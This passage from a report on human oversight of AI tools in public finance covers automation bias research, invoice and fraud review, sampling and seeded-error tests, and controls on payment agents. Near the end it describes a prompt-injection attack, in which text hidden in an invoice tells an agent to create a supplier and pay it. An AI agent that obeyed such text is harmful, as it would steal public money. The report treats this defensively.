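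Green thinks all three fail. An agency can satisfy the first by having somebody click "approve". Freedom to overrule helps only if people can tell good outputs from bad ones, and he cites evidence that they often can't. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain defendants whose scores favored release. On meaningful oversight, he cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the outputs.

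Green also argues that these policies do harm by making a flawed tool look safe and shifting the blame for its mistakes from agency leaders to front-line staff. If officials trust a tool only when somebody frequently overrules it, he says, they should improve it or stop using it. He would require an agency to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed human check works, and to get public approval before using it.

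Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his criticism applies to case-by-case approval and not to monitoring a tool across many cases. Much of his evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a reviewer cannot look up in the file as a clerk can look up the total on an invoice.

### Officials who know more than the model

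One reply to Green is that officials often have information about a case that the model lacks, and he acknowledges an exception of this kind. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of child maltreatment.

Evidence from tax offices is closer to public finance. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues had inspectors choose half of the audits in Senegal's annual tax audit programme and used a transparent risk-scoring algorithm to choose the other half. The algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion. They were also 17 percentage points less likely to take place, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the inspectors seem to have known something useful about the firms.

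*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that randomly varied whether managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. Using the algorithm cut the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Suggesting a completion date raised that share by about 4 points, nearly as much as having managers rather than the algorithm assign the cases.

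Officials can also do worse than algorithms. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared ways of valuing properties for tax in Senegal's capital, using estate assessors' valuations as the benchmark. Algorithms were more accurate and fairer than officials, and fully rule-based systems did better than hybrids that also used officials' judgment. The researchers attribute the gap to officials' limited knowledge rather than to collusion with owners. Senegalese officials therefore did better than an algorithm at choosing whom to audit but worse at valuing property. Inspectors may well know which firms hide income, but few people can judge a building's market price by looking at it.

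An agency can also design the review and test it. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether child protection workers had an algorithm's support when deciding which reports to investigate. With the tool, child injuries fell by 29%, and workers looked more carefully at the other information that the tool emphasised. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score acted more often on the highest-risk cases, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

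These results are impressive, but they compare officials who had a tool with officials who didn't, and neither measures how many of the tool's mistakes the officials caught. A team could do better overall with a tool while accepting nearly every error it made.

Green could also accept much of this reply, since he wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence. In one trial, Arni and Körtner (2026, *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*) gave employment caseworkers predictions of how long each job seeker would be out of work, hoping the caseworkers would put more effort into people at risk of long unemployment. The caseworkers changed their behaviour, but not in the way the researchers intended.

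### Automation bias and selective acceptance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An office can't distinguish the two just by measuring how often staff agree with the tool. Suppose software reads 95 of 100 invoices correctly and a clerk accepts 95. The clerk may have rejected exactly the five it misread, but a clerk who rejected five at random would have the same acceptance rate and would catch, on average, only one error in 20.

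Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran well-known experiments on automation bias in public administration. Participants in the Netherlands received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This does not show that people catch an algorithm's errors, because they could follow bad advice from both sources equally often.

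In their second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from a person or a machine. The researchers call this selective adherence. They then repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The childcare benefit scandal had happened shortly before, and it may have made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade over time.

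Reviewers can also accept recommendations selectively for reasons other than ethnicity. *'Just like I thought'* tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. This gives some protection against absurd outputs, but it also means that a tool rarely corrects an officer who is wrong. An officer may also treat a matching recommendation as independent support. For example, investigators who distrust restaurants could train a model on their own past cases and then feel vindicated when it flags restaurants.

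Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and rarely changed a decision to fit a score, partly because they thought the tool lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues found no sign that the caseworkers opposed algorithms on principle.

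Ignoring a score can also be a mistake. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites research in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Encouraging every reviewer to disagree more would therefore probably make most of them less accurate.

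*Bias in the Loop*, an article of the same name by Gavin Ugale (2026) in AGA's journal, applies these ideas to fraud examiners. Ugale directs the Program Integrity Alliance, a US non-profit that works on public spending. He distinguishes flaws in the model from the habits of the people who interpret its output, such as relying too much on a risk score or favoring familiar fraud patterns. For example, an examiner who has spent years on duplicate invoices might see that an invoice isn't a duplicate and clear the payment, even though the supplier doesn't exist.

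Ugale regards these habits as predictable when people decide under pressure, rather than as personal failings. He wants agencies and auditors to examine how people use a tool as well as how accurate its model is. This is an argument rather than a measured finding, but it fits the police results well.

### An experiment close to invoice checking

The experiment most like invoice review used tables of greenhouse gas emissions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value for a particular year and type of emission "according to the AI", and had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, basing the wrong ones on errors that language models had made on similar tables. They measured performance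 on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

| Planted error | Comparable invoice error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Confused digits and similar slips | $24,000 entered as $42,000 | 82% |
| A real value from the wrong cell | Delivery date entered as invoice date | About 77% |
| A value that broke the definition rules | Benches coded as building repairs | 31% |

Participants caught most errors they could see by comparing two numbers, but missed most of those that required applying a rule, even though the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. One table showed a correct value, but participants needed specialist knowledge to recognise this, and 79% rejected it.

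The participants were not trained clerks, who should do better on rules they use every day. But other features of the experiment probably made the task easier than real invoice review. More than half of the scored tables contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert. They also had only one value to check in each table, and spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. A clerk with 400 invoices to approve in four hours has 36 seconds per invoice to check all the fields.

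In the illustrative city whose software misread about 3,860 invoices a year, clerks who reviewed every invoice and caught 80% of the misread ones would still miss about 770.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether extra work discourages people from reporting errors. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. This group missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct values. The paper's summary emphasises the missed errors, but the group's overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. That difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The extra missed errors still matter to a finance office if missing a wrong payment costs more than rechecking a correct one.

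A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. It also didn't matter whether the first three values were all right or all wrong. Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. Fewer than half the participants had answered the attitude survey, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign scepticism, so this is weak support for choosing reviewers by their opinions of AI.

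### Missing cases and false alarms

Reviewers can't catch errors in cases they never see, so even perfect reviewers in the illustrative fraud office would miss the 200 frauds that the model didn't flag. When people fail to act because an automated system gave no alert, psychologists call this an omission error. The risk is greater if staff treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a payment is sound. DWP's blinded queue includes random low-risk cases, which is one safeguard against this.

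Alert fatigue is a separate problem, in which reviewers stop paying proper attention because most alerts are false. Only 14% of the office's flags are correct, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 86% of the time. That makes careless work hard to notice, and reviewers rarely have the satisfaction of finding a real fraud.

Most of what researchers know about alert fatigue comes from hospitals, where doctors dismiss a large share of the warnings from prescribing software. Many of those dismissals are correct, so a high dismissal rate doesn't prove fatigue. Fatigue would show up as people dismissing a larger share of true alerts after seeing many false ones. Direct evidence from public finance is scarce, and figures from medicine can't safely be applied to it because the stakes and the time available for each alert are very different.

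An office might not notice the problem because its records list missed frauds as false alarms. Suppose reviewers check all 5,750 flags and at first recognise 90% of the 800 frauds among them, but after months of false alarms recognise only 70%. They now find 560 frauds instead of 720, so the model and reviewers together catch 56% of all fraud, down from 72%. The records show 160 more false alarms, so managers may conclude that the model has got worse. If the office retrains the model on these decisions, it will learn to treat the missed frauds as honest payments.

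### Explanations and confidence scores

Vendors often say that explanations will help people judge a fraud score. Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts tested this claim at an online retailer. The retailer's software automatically approved most transactions and rejected a few, and the analysts reviewed the uncertain ones. The first experiment, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021), compared decisions made with the transaction data alone, with the model's score, and with explanations from three common methods that estimate which facts raised or lowered the score. The results favoured explanations.

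Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test under more realistic conditions. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, whereas the first experiment had used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions. Analysts could now pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, as they did at work. The researchers also measured the money lost through wrong decisions, so that missing a $5,000 fraud counted for more than blocking a $50 sale. They attached random or irrelevant explanations to some cases to test whether the content mattered.

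With these changes, the researchers found no evidence that the explanations added value. Three analysts are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the favourable result disappeared when the test resembled the real job, which is a good reason to distrust demonstrations on artificially balanced data. The Dutch police experiment also found that explanations had no effect on trust.

These findings are not a reason to give reviewers less evidence. The experiments tested explanations of the model, such as "account age raised the score." They provide little information about help that lets a clerk check the output, such as a link to the place on the invoice where the software found the total.

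Confidence scores may be more useful, at least to experienced staff. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* describes research by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, who surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms. More experienced accountants gained more from the AI software, possibly because they were better at interpreting its confidence scores and stepping in when the scores were low. According to PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?*, less experienced accountants sometimes accepted outputs that the system had marked as uncertain.

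This field evidence concerns classifying transactions, a task very close to assigning an account code to a city's invoice. But experience and AI use were not randomly assigned, and the more experienced accountants may also have had different clients. Displaying a score wasn't enough to make everybody act on it.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose showing people a few bands instead of a precise score, with the boundaries chosen to offset known biases. This might help people like the caseworkers who ignored middling scores. A clerk may not know what to do with a score of 0.83, but "check this field" is a clear instruction. The best boundaries would depend on the staff and the task, so an office couldn't simply copy another office's.

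### Training, time and deciding first

Training has a mixed record. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that people at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public, and argues that training in decision-making and AI can reduce the risk. The comparison can't establish this, because the academy selects its students, who also differ from the public in age and education. The paper also warns that reducing automation bias doesn't necessarily reduce the tendency to reject good advice. Clerks who are taught only to be suspicious could make more needless corrections.

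Giving reviewers more time seems to help a little. In Beck and colleagues' study, the total time participants took had almost no simple correlation with their accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, slower participants missed fewer errors but wrongly rejected more correct values. Participants chose their own pace, so these differences may reflect conscientiousness more than the extra time itself.

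Payments are usually delayed to give someone time to find new information. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled fraud is on the rise*, argue that AI should detect uncertainty early and slow down risky transactions so that people have time to judge them. They offer no experimental evidence for this, but the argument is persuasive when a supplier's bank account has changed, because the clerk needs time to phone the supplier and would learn very little from looking at the invoice for longer.

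Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice is meant to stop its answer from becoming their starting point. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made a first forecast about a municipal task, then a final one after seeing advice. When the advice came from two AI sources, they gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. Someone who first forecast $9 million and then saw two recommendations of $12 million would typically end near $11 million.

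People evidently keep their first judgements to some extent after seeing the advice. But every participant made a first judgement, so we can't tell from the experiment whether doing so improved accuracy. It would help only when the person's first estimate contains information that the tools lack. Deciding first suits a budget forecast or a decision about suspected fraud much better than invoice capture, where it would mean typing in the invoice by hand and losing most of the time that the software saves.

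### A second reviewer

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two people miss different errors. If each catches 77% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, about 5% get past both (0.23 × 0.23). Under the same assumption, about 48% of the errors that each person catches only 31% of the time get past both.

Reviewers tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of the easy half of the errors and 59% of the hard half, which again averages 77%. Two people working separately would then both miss about 8.5% of the errors, rather than the 5% expected if their misses were unrelated. They would miss more if the second reviewer saw the first one's approval and assumed the work was done. It can also become unclear who is responsible, since each can blame the other.

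A second clerk who repeats the same comparison may therefore catch fewer errors than one who checks something else, such as the contract or the delivery record. None of the experiments above tested this for public payments. Segregation of duties is still worthwhile because it helps protect against theft, even if it catches few honest mistakes.

### From the experiments to invoice approval

Routine invoices are easier to check than most of the decisions in these studies because the correct total, date and invoice number are usually on the page, where a clerk can compare them directly with the machine's reading. The poor record of judges who overrule risk scores is therefore weak evidence of whether a clerk will notice that the machine has read $24,000 as $42,000.

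The emissions experiment applies better, particularly its finding that people catch visible mismatches far more often than broken rules. Its exact percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for clerks. Training and familiar documents would tend to raise a clerk's catch rate, while fatigue and rare errors would tend to lower it, and only a test in the office can show the net effect. The next section covers how to design such a test. The accounting research is also relevant, especially to cases where an inexperienced clerk accepts a doubtful account code.

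The child protection trials are more relevant to fraud scoring than to invoice approval, because child protection and fraud staff both use a score to decide where to look. The retailer's fraud analysts did nearly the same job as government payment reviewers, but a retailer learns from disputed card charges which approved sales were fraudulent. A benefits office may never find out about its mistakes, so its reviewers have much less chance to learn from them.

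Selective acceptance probably matters little when a clerk is comparing totals, but it could matter more when the software flags a possible duplicate invoice from a supplier the clerk has dealt with for years and likes.

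## How to design and measure the human check

A finance office doesn't need a research budget to measure how many errors its clerks catch. The illustrative city receives 50,000 invoices a year and posts 35,000 of them without human review. It also forecasts its sales tax by machine, runs a chatbot for taxpayers and scores grant applications for fraud. Its finance director wants a check that she can defend to the council. The city and its numbers are invented, but another office can substitute its own numbers.

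*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) gives the most detailed guidance on the subject. It was published by COSO, a committee sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, and it adapts COSO's internal control framework, which many auditors use, to tools such as language models. It leaves sample sizes to the reader and its cases are illustrative, so it is more useful as a list of controls than as evidence that they work.

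### Listing the tools

The director first needs to know which AI tools the city has, and larger governments have struggled with this. New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools three years after the state comptroller criticised its approach, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that auditors in the Australian state of New South Wales have also recommended a central inventory.

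People disagree about what counts as AI. New York State's motor vehicle department left its facial recognition software out of its AI oversight, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). The director should therefore avoid asking departments whether they use AI. She could instead ask whether any program fills in a field, suggests a code, ranks cases, drafts text or answers questions for them. The answers will include some ordinary software, which is easy to cross off the list.

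She should put the same question to the vendors of the city's existing finance software, because an update may have added an AI feature that the city didn't choose to buy. Somebody needs to check the settings after each major release. A memo in Fresno, California, lists two dozen programs that city employees may use, some of them AI products and others ordinary software with AI features (Fresnoland, 2026). Such a list is useful, but it doesn't show which programs affect payments.

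COSO's sample entry for an invoice capture tool lists the tool's owner, purpose, data source, model, hosting and importance. The city should add the date of the last accuracy test, who can switch the tool off, and what staff will do when it is off.

### Ranking the decisions

One tool can make both trivial and serious decisions, so the director should rank decisions rather than tools. For each decision, she should ask how much money is at stake, how easily the city could reverse a mistake, and how badly the mistake could hurt someone.

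| Decision | Money at stake | Reversing a mistake | Harm to a person or firm | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an invoice to the right department | None | Easy | A short delay | None, apart from complaints |
| Suggest an account code for a small purchase | Small | Easy once somebody notices | Almost none | Sample |
| Pay a matched invoice under $10,000 to the account on file | Moderate | Usually possible on the next bill | Small | Sample |
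| Pay a larger invoice, or one without an order | Large | Sometimes possible | Moderate | Approval each time |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Up to the whole contract | Rarely possible | The supplier goes unpaid | Approval and a phone call |
| Refuse a $300 hardship grant | Small | Slow | Severe | Approval by someone who has read the file |

The worst of the three answers should determine the human check. If the director averaged them, the hardship grant would look fairly safe because the city has only $300 at stake, although the applicant may be unable to pay the rent without it.

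Whether a decision goes for or against a person also matters. In New South Wales, software scans images for drivers without seatbelts. People never see most of the images, but at least three people review each possible offence before the state issues a penalty, according to IDM. A city could similarly let software approve a grant application but require a person to refuse one. It would have to keep enough records to test the approvals later. The seatbelt programme promptly deletes images in which the software finds no offence, which protects drivers' privacy but makes it hard to count the offences the software misses.

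Requiring more approvals is not always better. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Is your approval process as effective as you think?* describes several people who sign the same form. The office would keep the approval of someone who uses personal knowledge of the transaction to verify the details, but remove that of someone who signs because it has always been done that way. A city should probably review its approvals this way before installing AI. Otherwise, it may count a signature that never involved any checking as its human safeguard.

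### Who can overrule and who can stop

COSO recommends that each tool have a named owner who has the authority to make changes and is responsible for the results. The owner has to be a person because, as the municipal bond issuer writing in The Bond Buyer points out, AI can't sign a memo or answer to a city council.

In this city, any clerk may overrule the tool on an individual invoice without asking permission. The accounts payable supervisor, or a deputy when the supervisor is away, may turn off automatic posting and send every invoice to clerks. The finance director decides when to turn it back on. Stopping the tool should be easier than restarting it, because a needless stop adds a few days of work, while a delayed stop can let hundreds of wrong payments go out.

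COSO also recommends separating the people who configure a tool from those who review its output. If the supervisor could lower the confidence threshold on her own, she could quickly clear a backlog by letting more invoices through without review. The city should require a second person to approve any such change and record the old value, the new value and the reason.

### Sampling what nobody reviewed

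The city believes fewer than 0.5% of its 35,000 unseen invoices are wrong. To test this, a clerk retypes a random sample without seeing the tool's reading, as in the calibration check. The clerk also compares each sampled invoice with the order, the receipt and the supplier's record, because the tool can correctly read a false invoice.

Suppose a share p of all invoices is wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen invoice is right is 1 − p, so the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which a sample of n invoices would have only a 5% chance of containing no errors, so the office solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the upper limit is about 3/n. If the office checks 600 invoices and finds no errors, the upper limit is about 3/600, or 0.5%.

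A single error raises the limit considerably. The same reasoning, with the chance of finding that many errors or fewer set at 5%, gives these figures:

| Errors in the sample | Upper limit | Limit with 600 invoices | Sample needed to show less than 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.5% | 600 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.8% | 950 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1.05% | 1,260 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 1.3% | 1,550 |

A good tool with a true error rate of only 0.1% still has about a 45% chance of failing the 600-invoice test, which allows no errors. With 950 invoices and one error allowed, the same tool would pass about 75% of the time. The city should choose the sample size before it starts, because a manager who keeps adding invoices until the result looks good will eventually get a good result.

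The sample has to include invoices with high confidence scores, because the clerks' corrections never include errors in those invoices. Fraud scoring has the same problem with unflagged payments. In the fraud office described earlier, the 94,250 unflagged payments included 200 frauds. A random sample of 600 of those payments would contain about 1.3 frauds on average and have a 28% chance of containing none. A sample with no frauds would still be consistent with about 470 missed frauds.

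An office can use its time better by sampling more heavily where it expects problems, provided it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. If it checks 10% of the payments just below the flagging threshold and 1% of the others, each fraud it finds in the first group represents about 10 frauds, and each in the second about 100. As with spending categories, the office should check all of the largest payments individually.

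Sampling measures the error rate but corrects few errors. Checking 600 of the 35,000 invoices would catch only about 3 of the 175 wrong ones. Sampling is valuable because the city can act on the result, for example by raising the threshold or fixing a supplier's template.

The city also should not wait until the end of the year to act on the results. If it checks 50 invoices a month and finds no errors in one month, it can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 6%, but the monthly sample can still warn of a large rise in errors. Suppose the city sends every invoice back to the clerks when it finds two or more errors in a month's sample. At a true error rate of 0.5%, this would happen by chance about once in three years. If an update had raised the rate to 5%, it would happen in the first full month about 72% of the time. COSO suggests monthly accuracy sampling for invoice capture,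 which would fit this approach well.

### Seeding errors to test reviewers

The clerks review the other 15,000 invoices. The city can measure how many mistakes they catch by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the queue. For example, an internal auditor takes a real invoice that the software has read correctly, changes the captured total from $24,000 to $42,000, and sends it to the clerks as usual.

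Suppose the clerks catch 42 of 60 seeded errors. Their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%. If 2% of the invoices in the queue are wrong beforehand, the share still wrong after review is 2% × (1 − 0.70), or 0.6%. That is 90 invoices a year, and the interval for the catch rate allows for roughly 60 to 130. The 35,000 unseen invoices still contain 175 errors, so better review of the queue can fix only the smaller part of the problem. (The 0.6% also leaves out correct values that clerks change by mistake, which the city should count separately.)

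This calculation is accurate only if the seeded errors resemble the real ones. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of swapped digits but only 31% of broken rules, which resemble wrong account codes. If clerks did as well as those participants, and the real errors were half swapped digits and half wrong account codes, the clerks would catch about 57% of them. An auditor who seeded only swapped digits would measure a catch rate of 82%. The auditor should copy the kinds of error found in the random samples and report a catch rate for each kind.

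The city can check the estimate without seeding errors by having a second person re-examine invoices that the clerks approved. Finding six errors in 1,000 invoices would match the predicted 0.6%, although the 95% confidence interval would be wide, at about 0.3% to 1.3%. This method uses real errors, but it counts only those that the second person notices.

Sixty seeded errors are enough to roughly estimate a team's catch rate, but not each member's. If six clerks get ten each and one of them catches seven, the 95% confidence interval for that clerk's catch rate runs from about 40% to 89%. Using such results in a performance review would be unfair and would encourage clerks to look for seeded errors rather than real ones.

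The auditor must record each seeded error in advance in a register that accounts payable staff can't see or edit. Without the register, a dishonest employee could claim that a fraudulent invoice was a test. The payment system must also hold each seeded invoice until the auditor restores the right value. The city should tell clerks that it seeds errors but not when. It should spread the errors over the year, because 60 errors among 300 invoices in one week would make everybody unusually careful.

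### Override rates and approval logs

An override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. UHY sensibly recommends tracking it and documenting each override, but the rate is hard to interpret by itself. If it falls from 2% to 0.5%, the software may have improved or the reviewers may be checking less carefully. Better software is the likelier explanation if reviewers still catch 70% of the seeded errors, as they did before, but less careful checking is likelier if they now catch only 20%.

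Comparing clerks' correction rates requires a large number of invoices. If 2% of invoices are wrong and clerks catch 70% of the errors, a clerk should correct about 14 in every 1,000. That clerk would make no corrections in 100 invoices about a quarter of the time, but almost never in 1,000, unless their invoices were unusually clean. Stampli's *Finance Index*, a set of answers from a company that sells invoice software, recommends tracking correction rates by approver and re-reviewing a sample of approved invoices.

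Approval logs provide more direct evidence. They should record when a person opened an invoice and when they approved it, what changed, and whether a person or the software made the change. Some governments can't keep such logs yet. *AI Adoption in State and Local Government*, by MGO, a consultancy that sells help with such controls, describes minimal or missing audit trails and human review that is often informal.

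A manager who approves an invoice three seconds after opening it has not had time to compare it with the order and the delivery receipt. The manager may have read the documents earlier in an email, so one fast approval does not prove that the check was skipped, but 200 in a month need an explanation.

An approval recorded while a manager was on leave is more worrying. The manager may have logged in remotely, but a colleague may also have used the manager's password, in which case one person may have both entered and approved the invoice. Or the software may automatically approve anything left waiting too long and record it under the manager's name. The city can find such cases by comparing the approval log with the leave calendar in a simple spreadsheet.

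These tests catch only careless or impossible approvals. A clerk who opens an invoice, answers the phone and approves the invoice five minutes later without reading it looks diligent in the log. If the city announces that it will investigate approvals made in under ten seconds, some people will start waiting eleven seconds. The log is best used to choose which approvals to re-examine, while the catch rate is best for judging whether the review works.

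### Setting a workload limit

If a careful check takes two and a half minutes, a clerk who spends four hours a day on review can handle 96 invoices. The city's 15,000 reviewed invoices average about 60 per working day, but there might be 250 a day at the end of the financial year. The director should decide in advance whether the extra invoices wait or other staff help. Otherwise, the clerks will rush, and the records will still show that a human reviewed every invoice.

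Limits on reviewers' workloads should also be based on pages or expected time, because files can vary greatly in length. San Francisco's housing office manually verifies spending on about 100 nonprofit projects each quarter, according to Cal Poly DxHub's *AI Streamlines San Francisco's Nonprofit Invoice Auditing*. The documents for each organisation run from 30 pages to over 800. At one page a minute, the smallest file would take half an hour and the largest more than 13 hours. A limit of two files a day could therefore give one reviewer an hour of work and another more than 26 hours.

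### Retesting after an update

The error rates and catch rates above apply to one version of the software. A vendor can change the model behind an invoice tool without changing anything on the clerk's screen. In one of COSO's examples, a legal team finds through quarterly monitoring that an update to character recognition has made the readings worse, and restores the earlier version within 24 hours. But with quarterly checks, a bad update could stay in place for almost three months before the team finds it.

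COSO recommends validating vendor updates before they go live. The city can keep a fixed set of perhaps 500 past invoices with known answers, including poor scans and the layouts of its largest suppliers. It runs the old and new versions on this set and looks at the invoices where the results differ. Suppose the new version fixes 12 invoices that the old one misread but misreads 30 that the old one got right. If the versions were equally good, a split of 30 to 12 or worse would occur less than 1% of the time. The city should then keep the old version and ask the vendor what changed.

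A better version can also cause problems if its confidence scores mean something different. A threshold of 0.95 that used to let through 70% of invoices might now let through 90%, so the city has to recheck the threshold as well as the readings. The clerks may also need new seeded errors, since the new version may make different mistakes from the ones they are used to.

Some vendors update their software for every customer at once and don't offer the old version. In that case, the contract should at least require notice of each update, and the city can send all invoices to clerks until it has finished testing the new version. The city should also run the test set every week, in case the vendor forgets to give notice. The vendor should never get the answers to the test set, since it could tune the software to those 500 invoices without improving it on others.

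### Changed bank details and a paper fallback

A request to change a supplier's bank account should always go to a person, however accurate the software becomes. Stampli also lists vendor banking changes, along with final payment approval, among the decisions that need a permanent human check. AGA South Dakota, a group of government accountants, makes the broader point in its slides *Optimizing Your Procurement Pcard W9 and Vendor Management Processes* (2026) that bad supplier data later leads to payment and fraud problems.

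The phone call described earlier works only if it is independent of the request. An employee who didn't receive the request should call the number on file and ask for a known contact. An incoming call doesn't count, even if the voice sounds familiar, because fraudsters can now imitate voices. If nobody answers, the city holds the payment. When someone confirms the change, the employee records the number, the time and that person's name. A second employee compares that record with the new account before the city pays anything into it.

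The city also needs a way to pay people when it has stopped a tool or lost the whole system. Without one, the official who is allowed to stop the tool will be reluctant to do so the day before payroll. A paper fallback can be simple. It needs numbered forms, a printed list of essential payments and approved bank accounts, two authorised signatures, and a limit on how much anybody can pay this way. Staff need to replace the printed list regularly and keep it in a locked cabinet.

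The riskiest moment may come when the system comes back online, because staff will be entering the paper payments while the software works through the same invoices in its backlog. This could easily produce duplicates, so the city should enter and match all the paper payments before it turns automatic posting back on. Practicing the paper process one afternoon a year would show whether staff still know where the forms are.

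### Software agents that post and pay

A software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out several steps by itself. An accounts payable agent might read an invoice, look up the order, email the depot about a missing receipt, post the entry and start the payment. COSO warns that such agents may be weakly authorised or have too much freedom to act, and that the way they route work can break segregation of duties without anybody noticing.

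Every agent should have its own login to the finance system. If it uses a clerk's login, the log will record the agent's entries as the clerk's, and the approval tests above become useless. A separate login also lets the supervisor block the agent without blocking the clerk. The login should give access only to what the task requires, and the agent should never be able to edit its permissions or its log.

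Spending limits need to cover totals as well as single payments. An agent with a limit of $1,000 per payment can still send $500,000 in a day by making 500 payments. The city could add a daily limit of $20,000 and a limit for each supplier. The payment system should enforce these limits. Instructing the agent not to exceed $1,000 is much weaker, because a language model can misapply an instruction.

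No agent should both create a supplier and release a payment to it. Agents read documents from strangers, and a fraudster can hide text in an invoice that the model treats as a command (prompt injection). The text might tell the agent to add a new supplier and pay it urgently. If the same agent can do both, one successful injection is enough to steal the money.

Dividing the work between two agents doesn't fully solve this. If both use the same model and read the same invoice, hidden text in it may fool both. A human colleague might report a theft or refuse to help with it, but a second copy of the same model provides much less of that protection. An agent can reasonably prepare a supplier record or a batch of payments, but a person should approve the new supplier, and another person should release the batch.

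An office that wants to try an agent can start by letting it propose entries without posting them. UHY recommends controlled testing against the existing process before expanding automation. Staff keep making their own entries, compare them with the agent's, and use the sampling method above to decide whether the agent should post any by itself.

### What the check costs

The cost of a tool should include the cost of human review. Suppose a clerk costs the city $48 an hour, so a check of two and a half minutes costs $2. Reviewing all 35,000 unseen invoices would cost $70,000 a year. If the clerks again caught 70% of errors, they would find about 122 of the 175 errors in those invoices.

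The break-even loss per error is the cost of one check divided by the product of the error rate and the catch rate. For the unseen invoices, it is $2 ÷ (0.005 × 0.70), or about $570. If a missed error costs the city less than that on average, after recoveries, reviewing all of these invoices loses money. For the clerks' queue, where 2% are wrong, the break-even loss is about $140. It makes sense to review more of the large invoices, where an error could cost thousands, and fewer of the small ones.

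Measuring the error rate costs much less than human review. At four minutes per invoice, entering a sample of 600 from scratch takes 40 hours and costs about $1,900. Cities that say they can't afford this have probably left the cost of errors out of their calculation.

The formula doesn't apply to decisions that hurt people. Wrongly refusing a $300 hardship grant looks like a $300 saving in the city's accounts, so careful review would never appear to pay for itself. The director has to decide how many wrongful refusals the city will tolerate, then budget for enough review to stay within that limit.

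To judge the invoice tool, the city has to compare it with the old process. Suppose typing in all 50,000 invoices used to cost $160,000 a year. With the tool, the software costs $60,000, reviewing 15,000 invoices costs $30,000, and sampling, seeding, retesting and management cost $25,000. The tool therefore saves $45,000 a year before losses from errors. It leaves 265 wrong invoices, 175 that the clerks never saw and 90 that they reviewed but missed. If the typists used to leave 200, the 65 extra wrong invoices, at $300 each, reduce the saving to about $25,500. If twice as many invoices needed review, the saving would be only $15,000 before losses from errors.

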